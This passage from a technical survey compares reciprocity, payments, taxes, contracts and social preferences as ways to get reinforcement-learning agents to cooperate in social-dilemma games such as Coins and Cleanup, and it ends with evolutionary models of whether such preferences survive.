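Lerer and Peysakhovich's alternative is approximate Markov tit-for-tat. They first train two policies by having copies of an agent play each other. The cooperative policy learns from the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to full altruism, and the selfish policy learns from the player's own reward. When the agent meets a new partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and follows a fixed routine:

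- At each step, it compares the partner's action with what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place.
- If the two differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each and records the partner's expected gain as a debit.
- When the total debit passes a threshold, it calculates how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than the debit, with a safety margin.
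- It plays selfishly for that long, then clears the debit and cooperates again.

A partner that takes a different route to the same coin gains nothing from the change, so it incurs no debit. The debit measures the partner's gain, so the agent is looking for the lowest charge that works rather than the Pigouvian charge, which would equal the harm the partner did.

The table shows average scores in Coins.

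| Agent's policy | Cooperative partner's score | Selfish partner's score | Agent's score against a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 68 | 109 | −56 |
| Selfish | −56 | 2 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 65 | 32 | −14 |

A partner earns more by cheating the altruist but less by cheating the reciprocator. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against each of these agents, it learned to cooperate only with the reciprocator. They couldn't repeat this in their second game, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2, because their learning algorithm became unstable.

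### Judging a partner by results

The simulations in this method are expensive, and the agent has to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, removed both requirements with an agent that looks only at its own rewards. The agent has the same two policies. It cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold that rises during the game, and plays selfishly while it is below. The threshold is

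T = (1 − ℓ)R_CC + ℓR_CD,

where R_CC is a low estimate of what the agent would have earned by now with a cooperative partner, R_CD is its average with a selfish one, and ℓ is its leniency.

They tested it in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it, but if left alone it swims across the lake, matures and is worth 3 to the other agent. With ℓ set to 0.05 and R_CC to the tenth percentile of simulated cooperative games, the reciprocating agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting it. A partner that has cheated can regain the reciprocating agent's cooperation sooner by leaving it extra fish.

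Rewards can be a poor guide to a partner's behaviour when they also depend on luck. In ordinary Pong, a partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating with the reward-based agent than by playing selfishly. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty for conceding a point from a certain loss of 2 to a 10% chance of losing 20. The expected loss stayed the same, but an agent that conceded five points had a 59% chance of losing nothing. In games of 1,000 steps, a selfish partner now earned 5.7 more than a cooperative one. Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges actions by their expected effects, a partner still earned 2.5 more by cooperating.

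### Matching a partner's helpfulness

Both agents follow a switching rule that the designer wrote. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes et al., 2019) instead gives agents an intrinsic reward for reciprocating. These "imitators" learn alongside a selfish agent, which learns only from its own reward.

Each imitator trains a network to estimate how much each of the selfish agent's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own future rewards. Eccles and colleagues call this estimate the action's niceness. The imitator adds up the niceness of the selfish agent's recent actions, with older ones counting for less, to get a total *N*. It then applies the same network to its own actions, and its intrinsic reward is

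−(N_own − N_other)².

The imitator therefore loses reward when it is either less or more helpful than the selfish agent, whereas an altruist never loses reward for being more helpful. The imitator needs to see the other agent's situation and actions but not its rewards. It also assumes that actions that would help it would also help the other agent, so the method works only if the two have similar roles and payoffs.

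In Coins, the network learned to assign an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and about zero to taking the right one. Pairs of one imitator and one selfish agent did better than selfish pairs, but fell short of the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think a sudden switch to selfish play gives a learner a clearer signal than gradual matching.

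Further experiments in Cleanup and Harvest used groups of four imitators and one selfish agent. In Cleanup, the selfish agent learned to clean the river from time to time, the imitators followed, and the group's return was far above that of five selfish agents. Return did not improve when the imitators copied the selfish agent's policy without matching its niceness. In Harvest, selfish groups picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas evenly spaced picking would average halfway through. Groups with imitators harvested more sustainably and earned more.

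The selfish agent never acquired a preference for cleaning. Eccles and colleagues took a selfish agent that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together without imitators. Cleaning soon declined, as we would expect if a government repealed a tax that had encouraged it.

### Keeping a balance of favours

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed the Reciprocator, which keeps an account of the help and harm that it and its partner have done each other. It measures a player's influence as the change in the other player's expected return, compared with what the first player's usual behaviour would have produced. The balance *B* changes at each step:

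B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on agent − agent's influence on partner.

The agent's intrinsic reward is the previous balance multiplied by its own influence on the partner:

B(t − 1) × agent's influence on partner.

If the partner unexpectedly takes a coin that lowers the Reciprocator's reward by 2, the balance falls to −2. If the Reciprocator then takes a coin that lowers the partner's reward by 2, it earns an intrinsic reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4 and the balance returns to zero. When the balance is positive, the Reciprocator earns intrinsic reward for helping the partner in the same way.

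Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a score near −1 indicates almost constant cooperation and a score near −2 almost constant defection. Two ordinary selfish learners scored −1.98 each. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator, it scored −1.06 and the Reciprocator scored −1.03. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which practises over many training runs to steer its partner's learning, scored −0.65 against a selfish learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, it scored −0.98 and the Reciprocator scored −1.06, so it had little success in exploiting the Reciprocator.

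In Coins, two Reciprocators soon learned to collect coins of their own colour and earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in published results for an earlier shaping method. The comparison is rough because the paper gives the penalty for losing a coin as 1 in one place and 2 in another.

The Reciprocator measures kindness by comparing an action with what the player usually does, whereas Rabin compares it with the other options the player had. This is a weakness because a partner that always cooperates becomes predictable, so its measured influence falls to zero and the Reciprocator has nothing to reciprocate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator then began to exploit its partner and returned to cooperation only when the partner defected more often, after which the cycle repeated.

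### What reciprocators need to observe

The table compares what the agents need during play. The two switching methods also need a simulator and both players' rewards to train their policies before play.

| Method | What the agent responds to | What it must observe | Players in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Partner's gain from cheating | Full state and partner's actions | 2 |
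| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | Its own total reward | Its own surroundings and rewards | 2 |
| Niceness matching | Effect of the partner's actions on its own returns | Partner's situation and actions, own rewards | 2 and 5 |
| Reciprocator | Balance of influence | Full state, everyone's actions and rewards | 2 |

Newer methods are designed to work without the partner's rewards even in training. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then estimates how the partner would fare by using its own value estimates with the roles reversed. Adding a multiple of the partner's estimated value to its own gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting a multiple gives a hostile one, much as if *w* were positive in the first and negative in the second. The agent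 switches between the two policies depending on how the partner behaves. Morri and colleagues report that, in two-player games including a small version of Cleanup, one such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The players' payoffs can differ in size, but both players must have the same actions and face the same kind of game.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for a learning rule that earns an agent the most over its lifetime against a mixture of partners, rather than specifying reciprocity themselves. The resulting rule uses the agent's own payoffs and both players' past moves, and it had the highest average score in a tournament of five two-player games. Self-play made up 40% of the initial training mixture, and in those games Lee and colleagues credited each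 copy of the rule with the average of both payoffs. This favoured rules that cooperate with copies of themselves, so the result isn't purely a product of self-interest.

### An informal tax or subsidy

The Coins scores can be used to compare a reciprocator's retaliation with a tax. Against an altruist, a selfish partner earns 109, which is 41 more than a cooperative one, and lowers the altruist's score by 124, from 68 to −56. A Pigouvian tax would charge the partner 124 for this harm. Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the selfish partner earns only 32, which amounts to a charge of 77. This is less than the harm but well above the gain of 41, so the partner does worse by being selfish than by cooperating. Cooperative partners also lose about 3 to mistaken retaliation, since they earn 65 instead of 68.

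Retaliation wastes part of what it takes, whereas a government could return the revenue from a tax to the group. The selfish partner loses 77, of which the reciprocator recovers 42 and neither agent gets the other 35. If the partner never changes its behaviour, the pair earns 18 in total, less than the 53 that an altruist and the same partner would earn. Reciprocity therefore helps the group only if partners adapt. Retaliation still benefits the agent that carries it out, which scores −14 instead of −56, whereas an agent that fires the fining beam in Harvest loses reward with each shot.

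Matching works like a subsidy. Suppose that in the four-player public-good game, three imitators each give a token whenever the one selfish player does. Her token then returns 1.6 to her instead of 0.4. The extra 1.2 equals the Pigouvian subsidy, but no planner has to fund it, and all four players end up 0.6 better off for each token she gives. She would still gain if each imitator matched just over half of her gift.

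### Mistaken retaliation

Two tit-for-tat players do badly if they occasionally make mistakes. If one defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting until the next mistake. If mistakes are rare and the game is long, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25.

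Approximate Markov tit-for-tat limits the damage by ignoring small debits and returning to cooperation after a fixed time, whatever the partner has done meanwhile. Pairs of these agents earned 63 each in Coins, 5 less than pairs of altruists. But an agent still counts a debit when its partner is only punishing it, so one punishment can provoke another. A higher debit threshold makes this less likely but lets a partner cheat more before the agent responds.

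The Reciprocator's account deals with this problem better. An agent that has just done 2 units of harm has a balance of +2, which rewards it for making amends. If the victim retaliates equally, both balances return to zero and neither agent has a reason to continue. The same formula can make a generous agent hostile, because an unreturned favour leaves it with a negative balance.

### Larger groups

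With more than two players, a reciprocator has to work out who caused a loss and respond without hurting anyone else. In the public-good game, a player who withholds a token to punish a free rider takes 0.4 from him but also a total of 0.8 from the other two players, who may then retaliate. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason. Eccles and colleagues point out that approximate Markov tit-for-tat has a further difficulty in Cleanup. The best joint plan has some agents cleaning while others eat, so an agent that is eating might be cheating or doing its part.

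The five-player results of Eccles and colleagues avoid most of this because each group had only one selfish agent for the imitators to follow. Suppose two of the four players in the public-good game are selfish and the other two match the average of what those two give. If one selfish player gives a token, each imitator adds only half a token, so she gets back 0.8 of a token and is better off keeping hers. In general, giving pays a selfish player in this game only if fewer than 40% of the group are selfish. A Pigouvian subsidy would work regardless of how many players were selfish.

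### Partners who never meet again

A selfish partner cooperates with a reciprocator only to protect future rewards. Near a known end to a game of Coins, it can take the reciprocator's coin and gain 1 point before the reciprocator can respond. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length so that the agents couldn't learn to cheat on a fixed last step. The threat of retaliation is even weaker in brief encounters. A driver who cuts in front of an automated car will probably never meet it again, so they have little reason to care whether it would give way next time.

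Reputation can sustain cooperation between agents that don't meet repeatedly, because an agent that cheats one partner may lose the cooperation of others. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes agents that learn both how to act and what signals to send. Their payoffs stayed about the same when the experimenters disabled direct reciprocity, so the agents were relying on reputation to decide whom to help. Such a system needs reliable information about how agents treated others, and a selfish agent has a reason to falsify that information.

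## Payments and preferences compared in the same simulated games

The clearest comparisons between payments and preferences come from two-agent Cleanup, where researchers have trained inequity-averse or fully altruistic agents alongside agents that receive payments. The conclusions these comparisons support depend on how the payments work, because some payments cost the payer almost nothing.

### Agents that pay one another

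An agent that wants its partner to clean the river could give it some reward for cleaning. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rarely discover this, because they learn from what happens within an episode, while a payment changes the partner's behaviour only after many episodes.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second network, separate from its policy, that decides how much to pay the others for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

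- The agents play an episode, and each receives its environment reward plus any payments from the others.
- Each agent updates its policy using that total.
- The agents play another episode with their new policies.
- Each agent calculates how different payments in the first episode would have changed the others' updates, and how this would have affected its own environment reward in the second. It then adjusts its payments in the direction that would have raised that reward.

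They proved that two such agents learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting always earns a player 1 point and takes 2 points from the other. A player becomes more likely to cooperate whenever it is paid at least 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. Its partner has a reason to widen that difference, because the partner gains 2 points when the player cooperates. The proof assumes that payments don't reduce the payer's own reward, but paying slightly more than 1 point to gain 2 would be worthwhile even if they did.

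When only one of the two agents could pay, it paid its partner to cooperate but defected itself, because it had no reason to cooperate without being paid. The pair's total was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

Paying for cooperation is also harder in larger groups, because the benefit of one agent's cooperation is spread over several possible payers. In the four-player public-good game, a player who gives a token loses 0.6, and each of the others gains 0.4. No single player would pay 0.6 for a gain of 0.4. The other three could each pay slightly more than 0.2, but each would rather leave the payment to the other two. Escape Room is an easier test, because an agent that leaves through the door gains 10, which is enough to pay several others to hold the lever.

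### A planner that collects taxes

A central planner can make everyone contribute. In the system of Hua and colleagues, the planner sets a tax rate τᵢ on each agent's latest reward and gives the agent a share dᵢ of the revenue. The agent's net payment is

−τᵢrᵢ + dᵢ Σⱼ τⱼrⱼ.

For example, if a harvester eats 10 apples and pays tax at 40%, the planner can give the 4 it collects to the agent that cleaned. It can also save revenue in a bank for later. The planner learns to raise the group's total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

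The paper's formula for the ideal tax contains two mistakes. Let *W\** be the group's total under the best joint plan, and *W* the total when agent *i* departs from it. The printed formula gives the agent

rᵢ + (W\* − W),

which rewards it for the loss it causes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defector lowers the total by 1, so it would get 6 instead of 5. Because *W* includes *rᵢ*, the expression equals *W\** minus everyone else's reward. An agent that maximised it would try to make the others as badly off as possible. The tax rate in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which is presumably what Hua and colleagues intended.

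Changing the sign gives the agent a reward of rᵢ − (W\* − W), which charges it the group's net loss. This charge is too small to stop defection in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent counts its own reward twice and everyone else's once, as an altruist with *w* = 1/2 does, but the game requires a *w* of 2/3 to prevent defection.

The correct tax covers only the loss to the others:

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rⱼ\* − rⱼ),

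where *rⱼ\** is agent *j*'s reward under the best plan. After this tax, agent *i* gets W − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ\*, so it does best by maximising *W*, as under any Pigouvian tax. The same formula works in games with many steps if expected future returns replace single rewards.

The mistakes don't invalidate the experiments, because the planner learns its tax rates by trial and error and doesn't use the printed formula, but they weaken the claim that the learned rates measure each agent's externality. Hua and colleagues prove only that the learned tax is "qualitatively" equivalent to the ideal one, and any rates that make the best plan more attractive than departing from it would produce the same total.

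### Planners that add rewards

Other planners add rewards without collecting taxes. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted the 2020 method to a planner that accounts for how its incentives change each agent's learning. In Escape Room, the planner learned to give each agent that pulled the lever a reward slightly above 1, just enough to outweigh the penalty for pulling it.

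A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved Escape Room in only one of eight runs, and that run had the same random seed as the tuning runs. Hua and colleagues' planner also learns by an ordinary method, but it reached the best total with both two and three agents. The bank or the smaller groups could explain the difference, but neither team tested these explanations.

Planners can also make harmful mistakes while they learn. The 2022 planner set income taxes in a simulated economy where agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses. Its objective was productivity multiplied by equality. It soon taxed skilled agents so heavily that everyone had nearly the same income after redistribution. Productivity then collapsed and recovered only after the planner changed its rates.

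*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) describes a planner that doesn't need access to the agents' policies or learning rules. It uses records of play to estimate which action is best for the group and which is best for the agent, and adjusts its incentives where the two differ. It reached the best total in Escape Room with groups of five and ten. When Guresti and colleagues reimplemented the 2022 planner, it also succeeded with five agents, but with ten the result was about as bad as with no planner. The 2022 paper reports success with ten, so a rival method's score can depend heavily on who implements it.

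### Contracts and promised shares

Agents can also agree on payments among themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a binding contract that specifies payments for particular behaviour and takes effect only if the others accept it. In Harvest, for example, an agent that picks apples in a sparse area might have to compensate the others. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which agents act in their own interest at every point in the game, reaches the highest possible total reward if all agents see the full state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts.

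An efficient contract can still be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 without a contract and 3 if both cooperate. One player could propose a contract in which both cooperate and the other hands over almost 2 of its 3. A selfish partner would accept, since it would keep slightly more than 1, and the proposer would get nearly 5.

Richard Willis and colleagues studied a simpler commitment in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2024), in which agents promise one another fixed shares of their rewards. Suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. It then gets

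s xᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ,

so it has the same incentives as an altruist with

w = (1 − s) / [s(n − 1)].

Willis and colleagues look for the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. It is 60% in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and 40% in the four-player public-good game. These shares correspond to the altruism weights of 2/3 and 1/2 that the same games require.

Unlike altruism, promised shares transfer reward between agents. Suppose the two agents in Escape Room each keep 90% of their own reward and give the other 10%. The agent at the lever bears 0.9 of its penalty of 1 and receives 1 from the other agent, so it ends with 0.1, while the agent that leaves gets 8.9. An altruist with the equivalent *w* of 1/9 also pulls the lever, but its own reward is still −1.

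Games with many steps have no simple payoff table from which to calculate the share. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents with different amounts of reward exchange in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. The estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. A designer can also use it to work out how much altruism the same learners would need, because a promised share and an altruism term give the algorithm the same reward up to a constant factor.

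### Inequity aversion in two-agent Cleanup

In 2020, Yang and colleagues compared agents that could pay one another with inequity-averse agents on two small Cleanup maps, measuring 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. Agents couldn't turn, so they had to go to the river to clean it. On both maps, the paying agents collected significantly more apples than the inequity-averse ones. Their return came close to that of a single controller that acted for both agents and learned from their combined reward, an approximate upper bound.

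With payments, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The inequity-averse agents learned to obtain apples but kept competing for them.

The ranking changed when Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that could turn. The table includes Guresti and colleagues' later comparison with full altruism. Each simulated group had two agents. The teams present their results as learning curves, which support only a rough ranking.

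| Comparison | Payment | Preference | Selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2020), both maps, no turning | Learned incentives: near the upper bound | Inequity aversion: clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| Hua and colleagues, 7×7 map, turning allowed | Learned tax: near the best | Inequity aversion: near the best | Near the best |
| Hua and colleagues, 10×10 map, turning allowed | Learned tax: near the best | Inequity aversion: very poor | Better than inequity aversion |
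| Guresti and colleagues, 7×7 map, no turning | Central incentives: level with altruism, or better if pretrained | Full altruism: high | Poor |

Hua and colleagues' tests contain no case where inequity aversion clearly helped. It did well on the 7×7 map, but ordinary selfish learners also came close to the best return there. Being able to turn probably made the dilemma easier. In the 2020 version the cleaning beam reached five squares, and on a map this small an agent that can turn might hit the waste from near the apples. On the 10×10 map inequity aversion did worse than selfish learning.

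The learned incentives from 2020 did even worse than inequity aversion on the small map once agents could turn. They failed to produce efficient behaviour on either map, and were unstable on the larger map even without turning. So the success of one payment method doesn't show that payments in general are reliable.

Hua and colleagues also tested five agents on a much larger map. The learned tax did well, and the agents divided into one full-time cleaner, two full-time harvesters and two that did both jobs. The harvesters paid heavy taxes and the cleaner received a large allowance. But the experiment did not include inequity-averse agents. It compared the tax only with selfish learners and two methods that give agents other intrinsic rewards. Testing inequity-averse agents would have given the most informative comparison, because five-agent Cleanup is the game in which Hughes and colleagues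 first found that aversion to being ahead works well.

### Why division of labour hurts inequity-averse agents

In two-agent Cleanup, the highest total reward seems to require one agent to clean and the other to harvest. A payment lets them keep these roles, whereas guilt leads the harvester to leave its role.

Suppose a pair that specialises gathers 30 apples, all of which go to the harvester, while a pair that takes turns loses time walking and gathers 24, or 12 each. If β measures the harvester's aversion to being ahead, specialising is worth 30 − 30β to it. When β is above 0.6, the harvester prefers to take turns, and the pair gathers 6 fewer apples. If the harvester specialises and gives the cleaner 15 apples, both agents are better off than when they take turns.

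This may be one reason why inequity aversion did so badly on the larger map, where walking between the river and the orchard takes up more of each 50-step episode. If so, the agents gave up some of the total for equality, and comparing totals shows only the loss. The comparisons include how work was divided under payments but not how evenly the inequity-averse agents shared their apples.

### Tuning and the cost of paying

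In every row of the table, the people who designed the payment method also set up the preference. In 2020, Yang and colleagues searched for good exploration settings and learning rates for all their methods, but the search they list doesn't include the strength of inequity aversion. They set α to 0 and β to 0.05, the value of β that worked best for Hughes and colleagues.

The same β can represent a different preference if rewards fade from the trace at a different rate. Yang and colleagues used a smoothing factor of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99. If each step multiplies their traces by both factors, an apple counts about 17 times in total. A β of 0.05 then adds up to about 0.84, so an agent that is ahead would keep only about 16% of an apple's value. This preference could be weaker or stronger than the one Hughes and colleagues tested, but it would be strong enough to discourage harvesting,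 as heavy guilt penalties did in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments.

Hua and colleagues say that their settings for rival methods follow earlier work, so any such problem may have carried over. Their listed settings also suggest that the taxed agents used PPO, a more recent learning algorithm, while the inequity-averse agents used a simpler actor-critic method. But the algorithm alone can't explain the inequity-averse agents' poor result on the larger map, because selfish actor-critic learners did better there.

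The 2020 payment method also made paying almost free, an advantage that no real payer would have. In Cleanup, an agent could give another up to 2 at each step, twice the value of an apple. The payer's objective counted each unit it paid as a cost of only 0.0001, and its policy didn't count the cost at all. Yang and colleagues chose such a small cost because a larger one drives payments to zero before agents can learn what the payments achieve. The published return counts apples and not payments, so the payments didn't inflate the score directly, but a harvester could offer more than it could have funded from its apples.

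The penalty for an unbalanced budget makes Hua and colleagues' tax more realistic. Since each tax rate is between 0 and 1, the planner can't charge an agent more than its immediate reward, even if the harm is much greater, as when an agent eats the last apple in a Harvest patch.

### Full altruism against central incentives

Guresti and colleagues compare payments and altruism most directly. Their altruistic agents both learned from the shared reward, equivalent to a *w* of 1. In good runs, agents that received central incentives matched the altruists' return. But the return became unstable late in training, so Guresti and colleagues restarted the agents from scratch every 1,000 episodes while the planner kept what it had learned.

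In a further test, new agents entered the game after the planner had been trained and its incentives fixed. These agents learned much faster than the altruists and reached a higher return. In theory, full altruism and a correct payment both make the best joint plan an equilibrium, so the difference probably comes from learning. An agent rewarded for cleaning learns at once that cleaning was useful, whereas an altruist has to wait until somebody eats the resulting apples.

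The test gave the payment method a head start, because the planner had already learned about Cleanup and the altruists had not. A designer who has to train a planner for every new game should also count the planner's training episodes. But the faster learning would be an advantage for a designer who can reuse the same incentives with many new agents.

Guresti and colleagues and the 2022 paper both reject the simple solution of giving every agent the average reward, saying it is known to produce poor results. The 2022 paper gives the example that sharing income equally lowers productivity. This objection applies to altruism only if agents have costs that the shared reward leaves out. Suppose ten people share their income equally, and an hour's work earns 10 but costs the worker 4 in effort. The worker gets back only 1, so a selfish person wouldn't work. A full altruist counts all 10 against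 the cost of 4 and works. Cleanup has no hidden effort cost, so sharing the reward there gives agents the right incentives, though it still makes learning noisy.

### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in what they achieve and in what they must observe. The next table shows what each method needs for training in the versions described above.

| Method | Who sets it | What that party needs to observe |
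|---|---|---|
| Learned incentives (2020) | Each agent | Others' actions, observations, rewards and learning updates, or estimates of those updates |
| Incentive planner (2022) | Planner | Full state, all actions, and agents' policies and learning updates |
| IQ-Flow | Planner | Full state, all actions and all rewards |
| Learned tax | Planner | Full state, all actions and all rewards |
| Formal contract | Agents jointly | The behaviour that triggers a transfer |
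| Promised shares | Agents jointly | Every agent's reward |
| Inequity aversion | Each agent's designer | A running total of every agent's rewards |
| Full altruism | Each agent's designer | Every agent's reward |

Planners see more of the game than inequity-averse agents do, which gives them an advantage on large maps. This information gap was smaller in the two-agent tests of 2020 because every agent saw the whole map. The paying agents still had access to one another's policies, but a version that estimated those policies also solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

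An agent that values others' rewards has to measure them, while a contract that pays for cleaning requires only a record of who cleaned. The contract can therefore require less information than the preference it replaces, if its designers already know which behaviour is worth paying for. In Harvest, a similar record might show who picks apples in sparse areas, and in traffic it might show which cars use a road at rush hour.

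A payer may also be able to learn how much to pay. In Helou's model, the payer first experiments to find which payments the agent will respond to, then uses them to steer its behaviour. If the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough, the average shortfall from the best possible combined reward shrinks towards zero. The payer doesn't need to know the agent's rewards in advance, but it needs time to experiment and an agent that won't deliberately mislead it.

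### Combining payments and preferences

The lone enforcer in Harvest already combined preferences and payments to some extent. Its aversion to earning less than the others led it to fine them, and the fines changed how the selfish agents behaved.

A more recent hybrid combines each agent's own reward with a learned reward for the group's resilience. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) trained two agents that shared a tree with 16 apples on a small grid, and disrupted the game to see how well the agents recovered. They scored episodes on apples eaten, apples remaining, inequality and how long agents went without food, and combined the scores so that a bad result on any one sharply lowered the total. They then fitted a reward function that gave more resilient episodes a higher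 total reward.

Agents trained on a mixture of this group reward and their own reward sustained cooperation, depleted the apples less often and maintained their performance under disruption. The method resembles altruism with a broader idea of what is good for the group. The agents transfer nothing to each other, so we can't infer from the result how a social preference would interact with a tax or contract.

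In theory, combining payments with altruism should reduce the payments needed. In two-agent Escape Room, a selfish agent needs a payment of just over 1 to pull the lever while the other heads for the door. If it doesn't pull the lever, the other agent gets −1 instead of 10, a loss of 11. An agent with an altruism weight of *w* therefore needs just over 1 − 11*w*. With a *w* of 0.05, this is about 0.45, so even weak altruism cuts the required payment by more than half.

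Inequity aversion could also work better alongside payments if agents compared what they had after the payments. In Cleanup, the harvester would then no longer be ahead after paying the cleaner, and the two could keep their efficient division of labour. If agents compared only the apples eaten, the harvester would still be penalised for having more, even after paying in full.

Aversion to being behind might prevent a deal. The selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma accepts a contract that leaves it slightly more than 1 out of a total of 6, but an agent with α = 1 would reject that contract, leaving each player with 1, and would accept only if it got at least 2.33. A proposer that knows this will make a fairer offer, but one that doesn't may offer too little and leave both players defecting.

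## Evolutionary models of whether social preferences survive competition

Guilty agents in Cleanup sustain cooperation only while very few other agents exploit them. An owner whose agent keeps losing to selfish ones can give it a different objective, and owners who don't may go out of business. Whether a social preference lasts therefore depends on how much agents with that preference earn compared with selfish agents in the same population.

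In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose actions to satisfy their preferences, but the material payoffs from those actions determine which preferences spread. An agent's enjoyment of returning favours does not itself help that preference spread. Preferences can spread because successful agents have more offspring or because others copy them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, users choose and instruct AI assistants, and less successful users imitate more successful ones.

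### Visible and hidden reciprocators

Agents in this example play the Prisoner's Dilemma one move after the other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When they move second, some agents (reciprocators) copy the first mover, and the rest (selfish agents) always defect. When they move first, both types choose whichever move will earn them more. Every agent plays both roles equally often, so the types differ only in what they earn as second movers.

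If agents can see each other's types, first movers cooperate with reciprocators and defect against selfish agents. As second movers, reciprocators then earn 3 and selfish agents earn 1, so reciprocators take over the population.

If types are hidden, a first mover knows only the share *q* of reciprocators. Cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 1, so first movers cooperate while *q* is above 1/3. When they cooperate, a selfish second mover earns 5 and a reciprocator earns 3, so selfish agents spread until *q* falls to 1/3 and first movers stop cooperating. Everyone then earns 1, and reciprocators have no advantage that would raise their share again.

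Partial visibility gives a result in between. Suppose a first mover recognises its partner's type with probability *v*. While *q* is above 1/3, selfish second movers earn 1 when recognised and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*v* on average. Reciprocators earn more if *v* is above 1/2. If *v* is lower, selfish agents spread until *q* falls to 1/3. Below that, first movers cooperate only with partners they recognise as reciprocators, so reciprocators earn 1 + 2*v* on average and selfish agents earn 1. About a third of the population therefore stays reciprocal for any *v* between 0 and 1/2.

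A taste for retaliation can help an agent survive competition for the same reason. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) studied agents that respond to harm with harm when it is too late to prevent the damage. He showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can be more successful than agents without one. If others know that an agent will retaliate, they have a reason to leave it alone, so it seldom suffers the losses that come with retaliating.

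### How much others can observe

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) established more general results for two-person games with random matching in *Evolution of Preferences*. If agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. For example, suppose everyone in a population defects. Newcomers that defect against the incumbents but cooperate with one another lose nothing when they meet an incumbent and gain when they meet each other, so they spread.

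If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, where any player who changes only her own action does worse, is stable. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so a few altruists whose preferences are hidden can't displace it.

Dekel and colleagues also found that a strict equilibrium may lose its stability if agents receive a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, however rarely. But *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often agents receive it. An occasional inspection that reveals an agent's true objective could therefore do more for cooperation than constant weak hints about it.

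Unkind preferences can succeed when other players can see them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that in almost every game a player can benefit from acting on preferences that distort her actual payoffs. In Chicken, a driver who is known never to swerve makes the other driver swerve. Dekel and colleagues' efficiency result relies on allowing a very wide range of preferences, including ones that treat an agent's own kind differently. If designers can choose only from a few simple objectives, selection among visible preferences may well favour stubbornness.

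### Who meets whom

Hidden preferences can also survive if agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which preferences are then stable. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from playing *x* against a partner who plays *y*. An agent that they call *homo moralis* maximises

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish. At κ = 1 it does what would give the highest payoff if its partner did the same.

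The index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that a very rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. It is 0 under random matching, 1 if agents meet only their own type, and 1/2 for siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random.

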